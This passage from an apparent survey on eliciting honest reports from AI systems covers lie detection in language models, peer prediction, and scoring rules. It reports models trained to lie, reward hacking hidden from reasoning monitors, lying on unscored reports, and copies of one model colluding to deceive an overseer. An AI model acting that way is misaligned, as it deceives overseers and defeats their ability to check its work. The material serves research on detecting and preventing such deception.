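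The most successful technique was to write the beginning of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This and a similar technique gave the guesser success rates above 90% for the instruction and the gender, but much lower rates for the secret word. Reading the models' activations also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case the activations contain little information about the secret.

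In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese open-weight models whose developers had trained them to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, so the researchers did not have to plant secrets themselves. They asked 90 questions on topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Over ten attempts per question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's answers contained 26% of the relevant facts. This rose to 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to these topics, though no technique removed every falsehood.

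Training on one kind of question improved honesty on another, which was the hope behind the original plan for the reporter. But we can't use this result to distinguish the two reporters, because a model that simulated a well-informed reader would give the same facts. Some of the gain may also have little to do with honesty, since fine-tuning on ordinary chat data helped too, perhaps by undoing part of the censorship training.

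The same models were good at judging their own answers when Casademunt and colleagues presented those answers as another model's work. The censored model detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored one. The smaller model did far worse when asked directly whether its last response contained inaccuracies. It reported inaccuracies more often after truthful responses than after false ones.

The results are much worse for models trained to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it. They therefore built 13 models that state a belief in their private reasoning and deny it in their answers. One of them uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, then says it has no information about the user's gender. The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors.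 Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer's activations | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the collapse comes from the researchers' thresholds, which they set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. The first probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time, down from 91%, so it retained some signal. Thresholds had also been a problem in earlier work, which credited this kind of probe with catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues got 73.2% after correcting an error in the released code.

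A fourth detector, a language model that read the private reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. This score overstates how well the detector works, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They see a circularity that is hard to escape, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires some way to detect the lie. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

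The two reporters can also tie when a probe is trained on labelled examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied probes fitted only to cases where the model complies. In those cases the model's answer is the true one, so you can't tell from the data whether the probe has learned to read the truth or the model's answer. Adding labelled examples of deception separates the two, at least in the simple secret-keeping game the paper tested, but an overseer who hasn't yet caught the model lying may have no such examples.

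## Scoring reports against other reports when no truth is available

An overseer with no outcome, judge or labels can compare what several agents report. Economists studied this problem for product reviews, since nobody announces a restaurant's true quality. Paying reviewers to agree with each other works badly, because someone who has a bad meal at a popular restaurant expects the next reviewer to have a good one, and so gains by reporting a good one too. A proper scoring rule can remove this incentive if it uses another reviewer's report as the outcome.

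### Forecasting a peer's report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, named this method peer prediction. It has three steps:

1. Each rater privately has a good or bad experience and reports one of the two.
2. The centre, which runs the scheme, converts the report into a probability that another rater, the peer, will report "good".
3. The centre scores that probability against the peer's actual report, using a strictly proper rule.

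In their example, half of all products are high quality and half are low quality. A rater has a good experience with probability 0.85 if the quality is high and 0.45 if it is low, so 65% of experiences are good overall. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the peer had a good experience is 0.712 given that the rater had a good one, and 0.536 given that the rater had a bad one. The table gives the rater's expected log score if the peer is honest.

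| Rater's experience | Reports "good" | Reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Bad | −0.76 | −0.69 |

In both rows, a rater whose peer reports honestly does best by reporting honestly too. The rater with the bad experience reports "bad" because the centre then uses 0.536 as the forecast, which matches the rater's own belief. Under a simple reward for agreement, that rater would report "good" instead, because the peer is slightly more likely to say "good".

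The centre must know how common each quality is and how likely each experience is, and the raters must share those beliefs. The raters' experiences must also be independent given the product's quality. Miller and colleagues warn that the method can fail if a rater has separate information about what the peer will say. They compare such a rater to a yes-man, who has an opinion about a project but also knows what the boss thinks of it. The reporter that predicts human labels instead of reporting what it knows is a yes-man in this sense.

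### Equilibria that convey nothing

Honest reporting is only one of the equilibria. If every rater says "good" whatever happened, each scores ln 0.712 = −0.34, while a rater who switched to "bad" would score ln 0.536 = −0.62. Nobody gains by deviating, and everyone scores better than the −0.63 that honest raters average. Always saying "bad" is also an equilibrium, but each rater then scores only −0.77.

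With two possible reports, changing the proper scoring rule can't by itself stop raters from scoring higher by all giving the same fixed answer than by being honest. Whatever the peer says, a rater scores higher by matching it, because the matching report implies a higher forecast of the peer's answer than the other report would. Honest raters sometimes disagree, so their average score is below a weighted average of the scores they would get if they all always said "good" and if they all always said "bad". At least one of those two strategies must therefore score higher than honesty.

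*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows how to choose the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports convey information. A further change to the scheme makes honesty pay more than the uninformative equilibria too. The results cover two signals and raters with symmetric beliefs. The paper also describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which online workers told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. However, the task took little effort, and nobody had told the workers that honesty was an equilibrium.

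Another remedy is to make uninformative agreement less profitable. Miller and colleagues subtract another rater's payment from each rater's, so payments sum to zero and the raters can't all gain by switching to "always good". *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) uses a market scoring rule. Identical uninformative reports are still an equilibrium under this rule, but they earn nothing, which is less than honest reports earn.

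Agents that learn by trial and error may still end up in an uninformative equilibrium. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that, when agents are paid only for agreeing, the uninformative equilibria are stable under broad conditions and the informative one between them is not. A small departure from the informative equilibrium leads the agents towards giving the same answer every time. This is worrying for reinforcement learning, which also adjusts behaviour step by step.

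### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) does not require the centre to know the raters' prior beliefs. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of respondents will give each possible answer. A respondent who chooses answer k receives

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ),

where x̄ₖ is the share who chose k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for k, yⱼ is the respondent's own prediction for answer j, and α is a positive weight. The second term is a log score for the prediction, shifted so that a perfect one earns zero. The first is a bonus for answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than respondents collectively predicted.

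With many honest respondents, the product example gives these bonuses:

| True quality | Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | 0.85 | 0.68 | +0.22 |
| High | Bad | 0.15 | 0.31 | −0.73 |
| Low | Good | 0.45 | 0.61 | −0.30 |
| Low | Bad | 0.55 | 0.37 | +0.38 |

Someone who had a bad experience assigns a probability of 0.21 to high quality. They expect a bonus of 0.21 × (−0.73) + 0.79 × 0.38 = 0.15 for answering "bad", compared with −0.19 for "good". Someone who had a good experience expects 0.04 for "good" and −0.34 for "bad". The honest answer has the higher expected bonus in both cases because people take their own experience as evidence about others, and so expect their own answer to be more common than the group predicts.

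The respondents must still share a prior, and their experiences must be independent given the true quality. Kong and colleagues point out that honesty is an equilibrium only with infinitely many respondents, and that other equilibria may give the same bonus. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts unanimity, both terms are zero. Honest respondents in the example average about 0.08 on the first term and −0.08α on the second, so honesty scores higher than unanimity only if α is below 1. Frongillo and Waggoner describe a later mechanism by Schoenebeck and Yu that needs only three agents, each answering a single question.

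### Comparing answers across many questions

If the raters answer many similar questions, the centre can measure how often they would agree by chance. The correlated-agreement mechanism described in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) pays a rater 1 for matching the peer's answer to the same question and subtracts 1 if the rater's answer matches the peer's answer to the previous question. In the product example, honest raters agree on the same product 62.5% of the time and on different products 54.5% of the time, so their average payment is 0.08. Raters who always say "good" match in both comparisons, so they earn nothing.

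A rater with a bad experience now has a reason to report it. The peer says "bad" about the same product with probability 0.464, compared with 0.35 for a different product, so reporting "bad" earns 0.11 on average. Reporting "good" loses the same amount. The centre no longer has to know the probabilities.

More general versions pay for mutual information, which measures how much information one rater's answers give about another's. Yuqing Kong's mechanism measures it with a determinant. Suppose honest raters both say "good" with probability 0.4625, both say "bad" with probability 0.1625, and disagree in each of the two possible ways with probability 0.1875. The determinant is then 0.4625 × 0.1625 − 0.1875² = 0.04. It is zero if either rater always gives the same answer. If one rater changes a fifth of their "bad" reports to "good", the determinant is multiplied by 0.8. The payment is based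 on the determinant's square, estimated from two separate batches of questions, so it falls to 64% of its honest value. Frongillo and Waggoner report that Kong's mechanism achieves the strongest possible form of truthfulness with a fixed number of questions.

These mechanisms can't detect a consistent relabelling. If both raters swap "good" and "bad" everywhere, they still earn 0.08, though a few questions with known answers would expose the swap.

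A shared cue unrelated to quality is a more serious problem. Suppose the raters all say "good" about products whose names fall in the first half of the alphabet and "bad" about the rest. Their reports always match on the same product and match half the time on different products, so they earn 0.5, about six times the honest payment. The determinant rises from 0.04 to 0.25. A rater who stays honest while the others follow the alphabet earns nothing. The proofs of truthfulness exclude such cues by assuming that a rater's only information about each question is the signal the centre wants.

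### Language models as peers

Two free-form answers from language models rarely match word for word, so an overseer can't simply count agreements. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a small model, the expert, to measure how much one answer helps to predict another. The expert gives the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another participant's answer. The second participant, called the source, receives

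ln P(peer's answer | source's answer) − ln P(peer's answer).

For example, if the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the source scores ln 2.5, or about 0.92. With honest participants and a well-calibrated expert, the average score is the mutual information between the answers. The expert can also receive a log score for its predictions, although the experiments did not use one. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest score if everyone shares a prior. If priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium, as long as there are many participants and experts, with priors drawn from the same population.

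To test the score in training, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. Four copies of Llama answered the questions, one of them under instructions to deceive, and the expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about sixty times smaller. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on direct judgements of quality, whether those came from the same small model or from one with 7 billion parameters.

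In a separate test of whether scores distinguish honest from deceptive answers, direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and so depends more on what the source tells it.

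The advantage disappears with a stronger expert. In one test, the correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A direct judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. When scores were averaged by subject, their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An overseer who used the score on general-knowledge questions would therefore often have preferred the less accurate model. Qiu and colleagues think the correlation may vary because models' prior beliefs differ less in scientific subjects.

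Scores also depend on how many participants are deceptive. With Mistral-7B as the expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, honest answers usually still scored higher, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. The deceptive participants followed similar instructions but did not deliberately coordinate. The next section covers the danger of deliberate coordination.

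Peer elicitation games, a 2025 proposal, apply the determinant score to several models that judge another model's answers. The judges are built on different base models and adjust their verdicts over repeated rounds, without retraining.

The peers can also be one model's answers to different questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues search for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The main part of their objective is a sum of log scores, one for each label, based on the probability the model gives that label after seeing the others. Giving every question the same label would make prediction easy, as with "always good", so they also penalize logical contradictions. Models trained on the resulting labels matched models trained on correct ones in tests of common misconceptions and of checking mathematical solutions.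 But as the poem experiment showed, the method finds only distinctions that already stand out to the model.

### When the peers share an error

Models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

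The effect of a peer's errors on a model's score depends on whether the model can predict them. Suppose a model is scored by correlated agreement on a set of true-or-false questions, half of which have the answer "true", and it knows all the answers. Its peer gets 10% of them wrong, answering "false" when the answer is "true" as often as the reverse.

| Peer's errors | Model reports the truth | Model reports its best guess of the peer's answer |
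|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10%, unpredictable | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10%, predictable | 0.4 | 0.5 |

As with mistaken human labels, a model gains from dishonesty only when the errors are predictable. If it can predict which popular misconceptions its peer has absorbed, it scores higher by repeating them. A model that honestly reports the same misconception also scores 0.5, so we can't tell the two apart from their scores.

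Adding more peers helps less than one might expect. If each of N models is right with probability p and the correctness of any two has correlation ρ, then, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out, the variance of the share that are right is

p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N,

which approaches p(1 − p)ρ however many models vote. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of models is worth only two independent ones by this measure. The three models in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had error correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. Combining them raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, where independent errors would have given about 9. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was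 right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

Choosing models from different developers doesn't solve the problem either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens at a rate of

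p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each misjudge 25% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both misjudge from 13% to 11%. Even if their errors were independent, both would still misjudge 6%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small effect in 15 open-weight models when they used probes to read the models' verdicts from their activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by the same amount, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second model would usually help more than one that is merely different.

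Agreement is more informative when wrong answers vary. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used several models to help choose among 12 candidate answers from Qwen3-235B. On every benchmark that still left room for improvement, agreement across models selected better answers than any other method without access to the correct answers. The paper attributes this to differences between the models' errors. The result applies better to problems with many possible wrong answers than to popular misconceptions, where most models give the same wrong answer.

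The Bayesian truth serum can favour the truth over a popular misconception if some respondents know the correct answer. Suppose 70% of respondents say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and expect 95% to agree. The other 30% say Canberra and correctly expect 30% to agree. The group's combined prediction for Canberra is about 9%, so that answer earns a bonus of 1.25, while Sydney earns −0.21. But if every model says Sydney and predicts that the others will too, the score is zero, the same as for a fact that everyone knows.

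An overseer can detect some shared errors without labels by asking models about a claim and its opposite. If two models accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must share an error, whichever statement is true. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this check could show without labels that at least 11% were false. The check misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues also used labelled examples to train a detector that recognizes shared errors from the models' activations. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65% of the time on new datasets.

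## Agents with other aims, and agents that collude

Shared errors distort scores even when every model tries to answer well. A strictly proper score can also fail to secure honest reports when the agent cares about something besides its own score, even if the overseer observes every outcome perfectly. The honesty guarantee depends on the agent caring only about its score, which is hard to check because the overseer sees reports and outcomes but not the agent's aims.

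### The price of a lie

Suppose an agent has written some code and believes there is a 0.2 chance that it contains a security flaw. The overseer asks for this probability, later tests the code thoroughly, and penalizes the agent by the Brier score multiplied by a stake s. Misreporting raises the expected penalty by s times the squared gap between report and belief, so reporting 0 raises it by 0.04s. If the agent gains more than 0.04s from the overseer believing the code is flawless, it does better by lying.

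A smaller lie may be enough. Suppose the overseer releases the code even if the reported chance of a flaw is just under 5%, and the agent values the release at 1. The table shows how large the stake must be to keep the agent honest.

| Agent's belief that there is a flaw | Expected cost of reporting 0.05 | Stake needed to deter the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.0001s | 10,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.0025s | 400 |
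| 0.20 | 0.0225s | 44 |
| 0.50 | 0.2025s | 5 |

The scoring rule penalizes lies least when the agent's belief is near the threshold, which is also where they mislead the overseer least. But even at a belief of 0.2, deterring the lie takes a stake 44 times the agent's benefit from it, and an overseer who doesn't know what the agent wants can't calculate that benefit. The log score penalizes this lie about six times as heavily, so a smaller stake is enough, but the overseer still can't calculate how large it must be.

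If the benefit grows steadily as the report falls, no finite stake is enough to make the agent report honestly, because the penalty for a small enough lie is always less than the benefit. An agent that gains b for each unit by which it lowers its report does best by understating its belief by b/(2s), where s is the stake. Raising the stake therefore shrinks the lie. If b is a tenth of the stake, an agent that believes 0.20 reports 0.15.

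Lying also lowers the agent's expected reward only on reports that it expects the overseer to score. If the overseer scores one report in a hundred, chosen at random, the expected loss from hiding the flaw falls from 0.04s to 0.0004s unless the stake rises a hundredfold. An agent that can tell which reports will be scored can be honest on those and lie on the rest without penalty.

Training differs from payment because a reinforcement learning algorithm does not account for any benefit outside the reward. It therefore discourages every lie that the model tries and that lowers the reward, regardless of the model's aims. This may weaken the outside aim, or it may leave the aim unchanged if the model reports honestly throughout training and lies only once the scoring stops.

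The outside benefit can simply be influence. Frongillo and Waggoner describe research on algorithms that learn which experts to follow based on their past forecasts. Experts who want to be chosen may misreport, even if each forecast receives a proper score. Some of these algorithms make honesty exactly optimal, while others achieve only approximate honesty in exchange for better learning.

### Risk-averse and risk-seeking agents

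The guarantee also assumes that the agent cares only about its average score, not how much it varies. Suppose the score is 1 − (x − r)², which lies between 0 and 1, and the agent's belief is 0.8. An honest report scores 0.96 after a yes and 0.36 after a no. A risk-averse agent whose utility is the square root of its score does better by reporting about 0.74, which scores 0.93 after a yes and 0.45 after a no. A risk-seeking agent whose utility is the square of its score does best by reporting 1.

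Rewarding reports with chances of winning a fixed prize, as Healy describes, avoids this distortion. Reinforcement learning algorithms normally average rewards and so are neutral towards risk. But a developer who caps or compresses the scores before the update introduces the same distortion.

### Contests in which only the best score wins

Outside experimental laboratories, organisers rarely pay forecasters their scores. They usually rank forecasters and reward those at the top. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains that forecasters in such a contest want to outscore their rivals, and that exaggerating their reports often improves their chances of doing so.

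In their example, one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they consider 20% likely. By reporting 0.95 instead, they would win whenever the event happens, which raises their chance of winning to 80% by their own estimate.

Real contestants do reason this way. In an interview, the winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, run by the machine-learning platform Kaggle, described combining a model of the games with a model of competitors' entries to choose the submission most likely to win a prize. Noise in the outcomes adds another distortion. *WOMAC* (2025), a paper on prediction contests, notes that weaker experts can win by luck, so a strong expert may do better by imitating them.

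Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic winner can make honesty strictly optimal. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some dishonest report must do as well as the honest one. They therefore choose the winner by lottery. With n forecasters and scores R between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins with probability

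1/n + (1/n) · (Rᵢ − average score of the others).

Forecaster i's report doesn't affect the others' scores, so i's chance of winning is also a strictly proper score. The table applies this to the forecaster who believes 0.8, using R = 1 − (x − r)² and a rival who reports 0.9.

| Report | Chance of winning if the best score wins | Chance of winning the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.505 |
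| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.494 |

Honest reporting now gives a forecaster the better chance of winning the prize, and because each forecaster either wins it or doesn't, attitudes to risk no longer matter. Witkowski and colleagues also warn against dividing each score by the sum of all the scores, which is improper for the same reason that meteorologists' skill scores are.

Skill barely affects who wins the lottery. If the true probability is 0.8, the more accurate forecaster wins 50.5% of the time. A version for many independent events holds one lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 1 as events are added, but it takes about 27,000 events to reach 95% if the gap in skill is the same on every event. Giving the prize to the forecaster with the highest total score would take only about 170 events if everyone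 reported honestly, but forecasters would have no reason to do so under that rule. Frongillo and Waggoner describe a later design that needs fewer events because it only requires reports to be approximately honest.

AI developers can create such contests by accident. For example, when GRPO compares two outputs, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between their scores and leaves only their ranking. A developer who trains many models and keeps the one with the best total score is also running a contest, and if there are few questions, the winner may well be a model that exaggerated its probabilities and got lucky.

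### When a report affects another reward

A model's report about its own work can change the reward for that work. Suppose a model passes a coding test by tampering with it and receives a reward of 1. The developer then asks whether it cheated, gives a reward of s for a true answer, and takes back the original reward if the model admits cheating. Admitting it gains the model s and loses it 1, so the model gets more reward by denying it whenever s is below 1.

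OpenAI tried to remove this conflict with a method it calls confession training, which it tested on GPT-5 Thinking in 2025. After the model answers, the developer asks it for a separate account of where the answer fell short of the instructions. The reward for this confession depends only on how honest a grader judges it to be, and the confession does not affect the reward for the original answer. In the example above, the model keeps its reward of 1 whether or not it admits the misbehaviour, and gains s if it does. OpenAI found that the model often admitted misbehaviour that its main answer had concealed, and that training modestly improved its honesty.

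Separating the rewards removes the penalty for confessing but doesn't ensure that the confession is true. The grader can reward an honest confession only if it can recognise one, so the method depends on honesty being easier for the model than inventing a convincing excuse. A model whose aims depend on what people do with its confessions would still have an incentive to lie if, for example, it expected developers to retrain it to remove whatever it admitted.

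Google found evidence in 2026 of the effects of not separating the rewards. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which come from one small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to reward hacking (earning reward by shortcuts that defeat the purpose of the task) became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

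If the signs in the solutions track the true number of hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. The incentive is the same as in the coding example, where an admission loses more than it gains, although here the reasoning was not a stated probability and the penalty was not a scoring rule.

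### A guaranteed profit from agreeing

Agents that care only about money or score can still gain by lying together. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) considers experts who receive separate strictly proper scores and can share their winnings. Suppose one expert believes an event has probability 0.4 and the other believes 0.6. If both report honestly, one gets a Brier score of −0.36 and the other −0.16, for a total of −0.52. If both report 0.5, each gets −0.25, which raises their combined score by 0.02 whether or not the event happens.

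Economists call this kind of riskless profit arbitrage. Under the Brier score, experts who all report their average belief together gain the sum of the squared distances between their beliefs and that average. Experts who believe 0.2 and 0.8 therefore gain 0.18, nine times as much as the first pair. Chun and Shachter prove that every smooth, strictly proper rule for yes-or-no questions allows arbitrage whenever the experts disagree. The experts guarantee the profit by all reporting the probability q at which the slope of the convex curve G equals the average of its slopes at their beliefs. For the log score, the log odds of q are the average of the experts' log odds.

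The experts don't need to know about the arrangement. An intermediary such as a website could collect their forecasts, pay each expert the score their forecast would have earned, submit the average in every expert's name, and keep the difference. A program that coordinates several AI models could do the same if it averaged their answers and returned the average as each model's separate opinion.

If the experts all report the plain average of their forecasts, the overseer still learns that average, but not whether the experts disagree or which of them to trust. Colluders may also report something other than the average. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example with beliefs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, where any common report between 0.546 and 0.637 guarantees a profit.

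Making the payments sum to zero protects the overseer's budget but not the other experts. Suppose each of three experts receives their own score minus the average of the other two scores. If two experts whose probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6 both report 0.5, they gain 0.01 between them and the third loses 0.01. Chun and Shachter find that in large groups of similar experts, the colluders' total profit is greatest when they hold half of the stakes, because the profit comes from the experts left out. Hanson's market scoring rule is also vulnerable to collusion if an outsider trades before each colluder and the outsiders' reports don't respond to the colluders' trades.

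### Payments that resist collusion

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper payment could rule out arbitrage. The simplest payments that do rule it out are proper but not strictly proper. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that if each expert's payment depends only on their own report, a proper rule prevents arbitrage exactly when it offers at most two choices. One example is the zero-one score, which reveals only whether a belief is above or below one half.

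They also propose paying every expert the score of the median report. Colluders can change their payments only by moving the median, and any such move lowers their total for at least one outcome. An expert never loses by being honest, and every lie would be costly for some reports by the others. But the median rule pays good and bad forecasters the same amount. Adding a small share of the median score to the zero-one score fixes this without allowing arbitrage.

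Freeman and colleagues also found a strictly proper payment that prevents arbitrage if all reports stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. With n experts whose reports add up to T, expert i receives

(T − n/2)ᵏ + k(x − rᵢ)(T − n/2)ᵏ⁻¹,

where k is a large even number. With five experts and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, k must be more than 35, and the authors estimate that payments could reach about 10¹³. The incentive in ordinary cases is tiny by comparison. Suppose the other four experts average 0.5 and the fifth believes 0.6. With k = 36, being honest instead of reporting 0.5 earns the fifth expert an extra 10⁻³⁶ in expectation, which no training algorithm could detect.

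Neyman and Roughgarden settled the question a year later with a much more practical payment. Writing B for the Brier score, each of m experts receives

B(rᵢ, x) − (m − 1)² · B(r̄, x) + βq,

where r̄ is the average of the other experts' reports and q is the probability that this average gives to what happened. The constant β must be negative or at least 2(m − 1)². Only the first term depends on the expert's own report, so the payment is strictly proper. The other terms make a coalition's total depend only on the sum of its members' reports, and ensure that changing this sum lowers the total for one of the outcomes.

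Suppose the third expert in the earlier example reports 0.5 and β is −1. The pair who believe 0.4 and 0.6 now receive a total of 0.50 whether they report honestly or both report 0.5. If both report 0.6, they receive a total of 0.20 after a yes and 0.80 after a no, so they can no longer guarantee a profit.

Colluding experts can still profit on average. Suppose all three experts believe 0.5. Each expects 0.25 from honesty, but if all three report 1, each receives −1 after a yes and 3 after a no, for an average of 1. Neyman and Roughgarden point out this weakness and leave open whether any strictly proper payment avoids it. For copies of one model, the new payment may be worse than the ordinary Brier score. Copies that hold the same belief gain nothing by colluding under the Brier score, because the honest report maximizes each copy's expected score and so also their total. Under the new payment,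 they would expect to gain by all claiming certainty.

### Bluffing in a market

A trader who can trade more than once may gain by misleading the others, even without colluding with anyone. Under Hanson's scoring rule the intermediate scores cancel, so a bluffer gains only if the bluff leads another trader to make a mistake that the bluffer can correct.

Suppose Alice and Bob each privately toss a fair coin, then trade in a market on whether both coins show heads. The price starts at 0.25. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. If Alice has heads, an honest first trade moves the price to 0.5. If she has tails, the coins can't both be heads, so an honest first trade moves the price to 0.

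Suppose Alice has tails but moves the price to 0.5. If Bob has heads and trusts her, he concludes that both coins show heads and moves the price to 1. Alice then moves it to 0 and collects the whole difference in score between the two prices. If Bob has tails, he moves the price to 0 himself. The table shows Alice's total payment under the Brier score.

| Alice's first trade | Bob has heads | Bob has tails | Average |
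|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, to 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Bluff, to 0.5 | 0.8125 | −0.1875 | 0.3125 |

The bluff earns five times as much as honest reporting. Bob loses 0.75 when he falls for it, so he will stop trusting the price if he expects bluffs. The market will then combine the two traders' knowledge later or less completely.

Whether bluffing is profitable depends on how the traders' signals are related. Yiling Chen and co-authors proved in 2010 that under the log score, immediate honesty is an equilibrium if the signals are independent once the answer is known, but not if they are independent beforehand, as the coin tosses are. Each toss is more useful to a trader who knows the other, so a false hint about one makes the other misleading. Frongillo and Waggoner mention similar work relating the success of prediction markets to whether traders' signals can substitute for each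 other.

An overseer can prevent this kind of bluffing by letting each agent trade only once, but only if the agents are independent. Otherwise, Alice could bluff in the first round and have a partner, or a second copy of herself, collect the profit.

### Zero-sum pairs with a shared aim

With two agents, the overseer can rule out joint gains by giving each one its own score minus the other's. Neyman and Roughgarden note that if the underlying rule is strictly proper, this method is too, and that it prevents arbitrage because the two agents' totals always sum to zero. Hudson uses the same method to stop predictors from steering decisions, but his version for larger groups doesn't prevent collusion, as the three-expert example shows.

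Cooperation between predictors that want only a high score can even help the overseer. In one of Hudson's variants, the overseer averages the predictions for each action and takes the action with the best average. The proof for this variant covers two predictors, because with more, one honest predictor may not be able to outweigh several others that understate the best action's value. Hudson notes that the proof works for any number of predictors if they can form coalitions, because the others can then correct a lie together, raising their own scores and lowering the liar's.

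The result is very different if both agents want something outside the game. In the earlier example of code with a 0.2 chance of a flaw, two reviewers might both want the overseer to release the code, even though an honest report from either would stop the release. The table shows one reviewer's expected payment, excluding the value of the release. For the separate scores, it shows how much less the reviewer would expect to be paid than for an honest report.

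| What the two reviewers report | Separate Brier scores | Own score minus the other's |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0 | 0 |
| This one reports 0, the other is honest | −0.04s | −0.04s |
| Both report 0 | −0.04s | 0 |
| This one is honest, the other reports 0 | 0 | +0.04s |

With separate scores, the joint lie lowers the reviewers' combined score by 0.08s. The zero-sum payment removes that penalty along with the profit from colluding on scores, so the only remaining protection is the 0.04s that either reviewer could gain by reporting honestly while the other lies.

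A reviewer that takes the other's report as fixed will abandon a joint lie and report honestly if 0.04s is worth more to it than the release. Two copies of one model may not reason that way. If they have the same aims, see the same code and think alike, each can expect the other to reach the same decision. Being the only one to report honestly is then not a realistic option. The copies will either both report honestly or both lie, and they earn the same reward either way, so they can both choose to lie without communicating.

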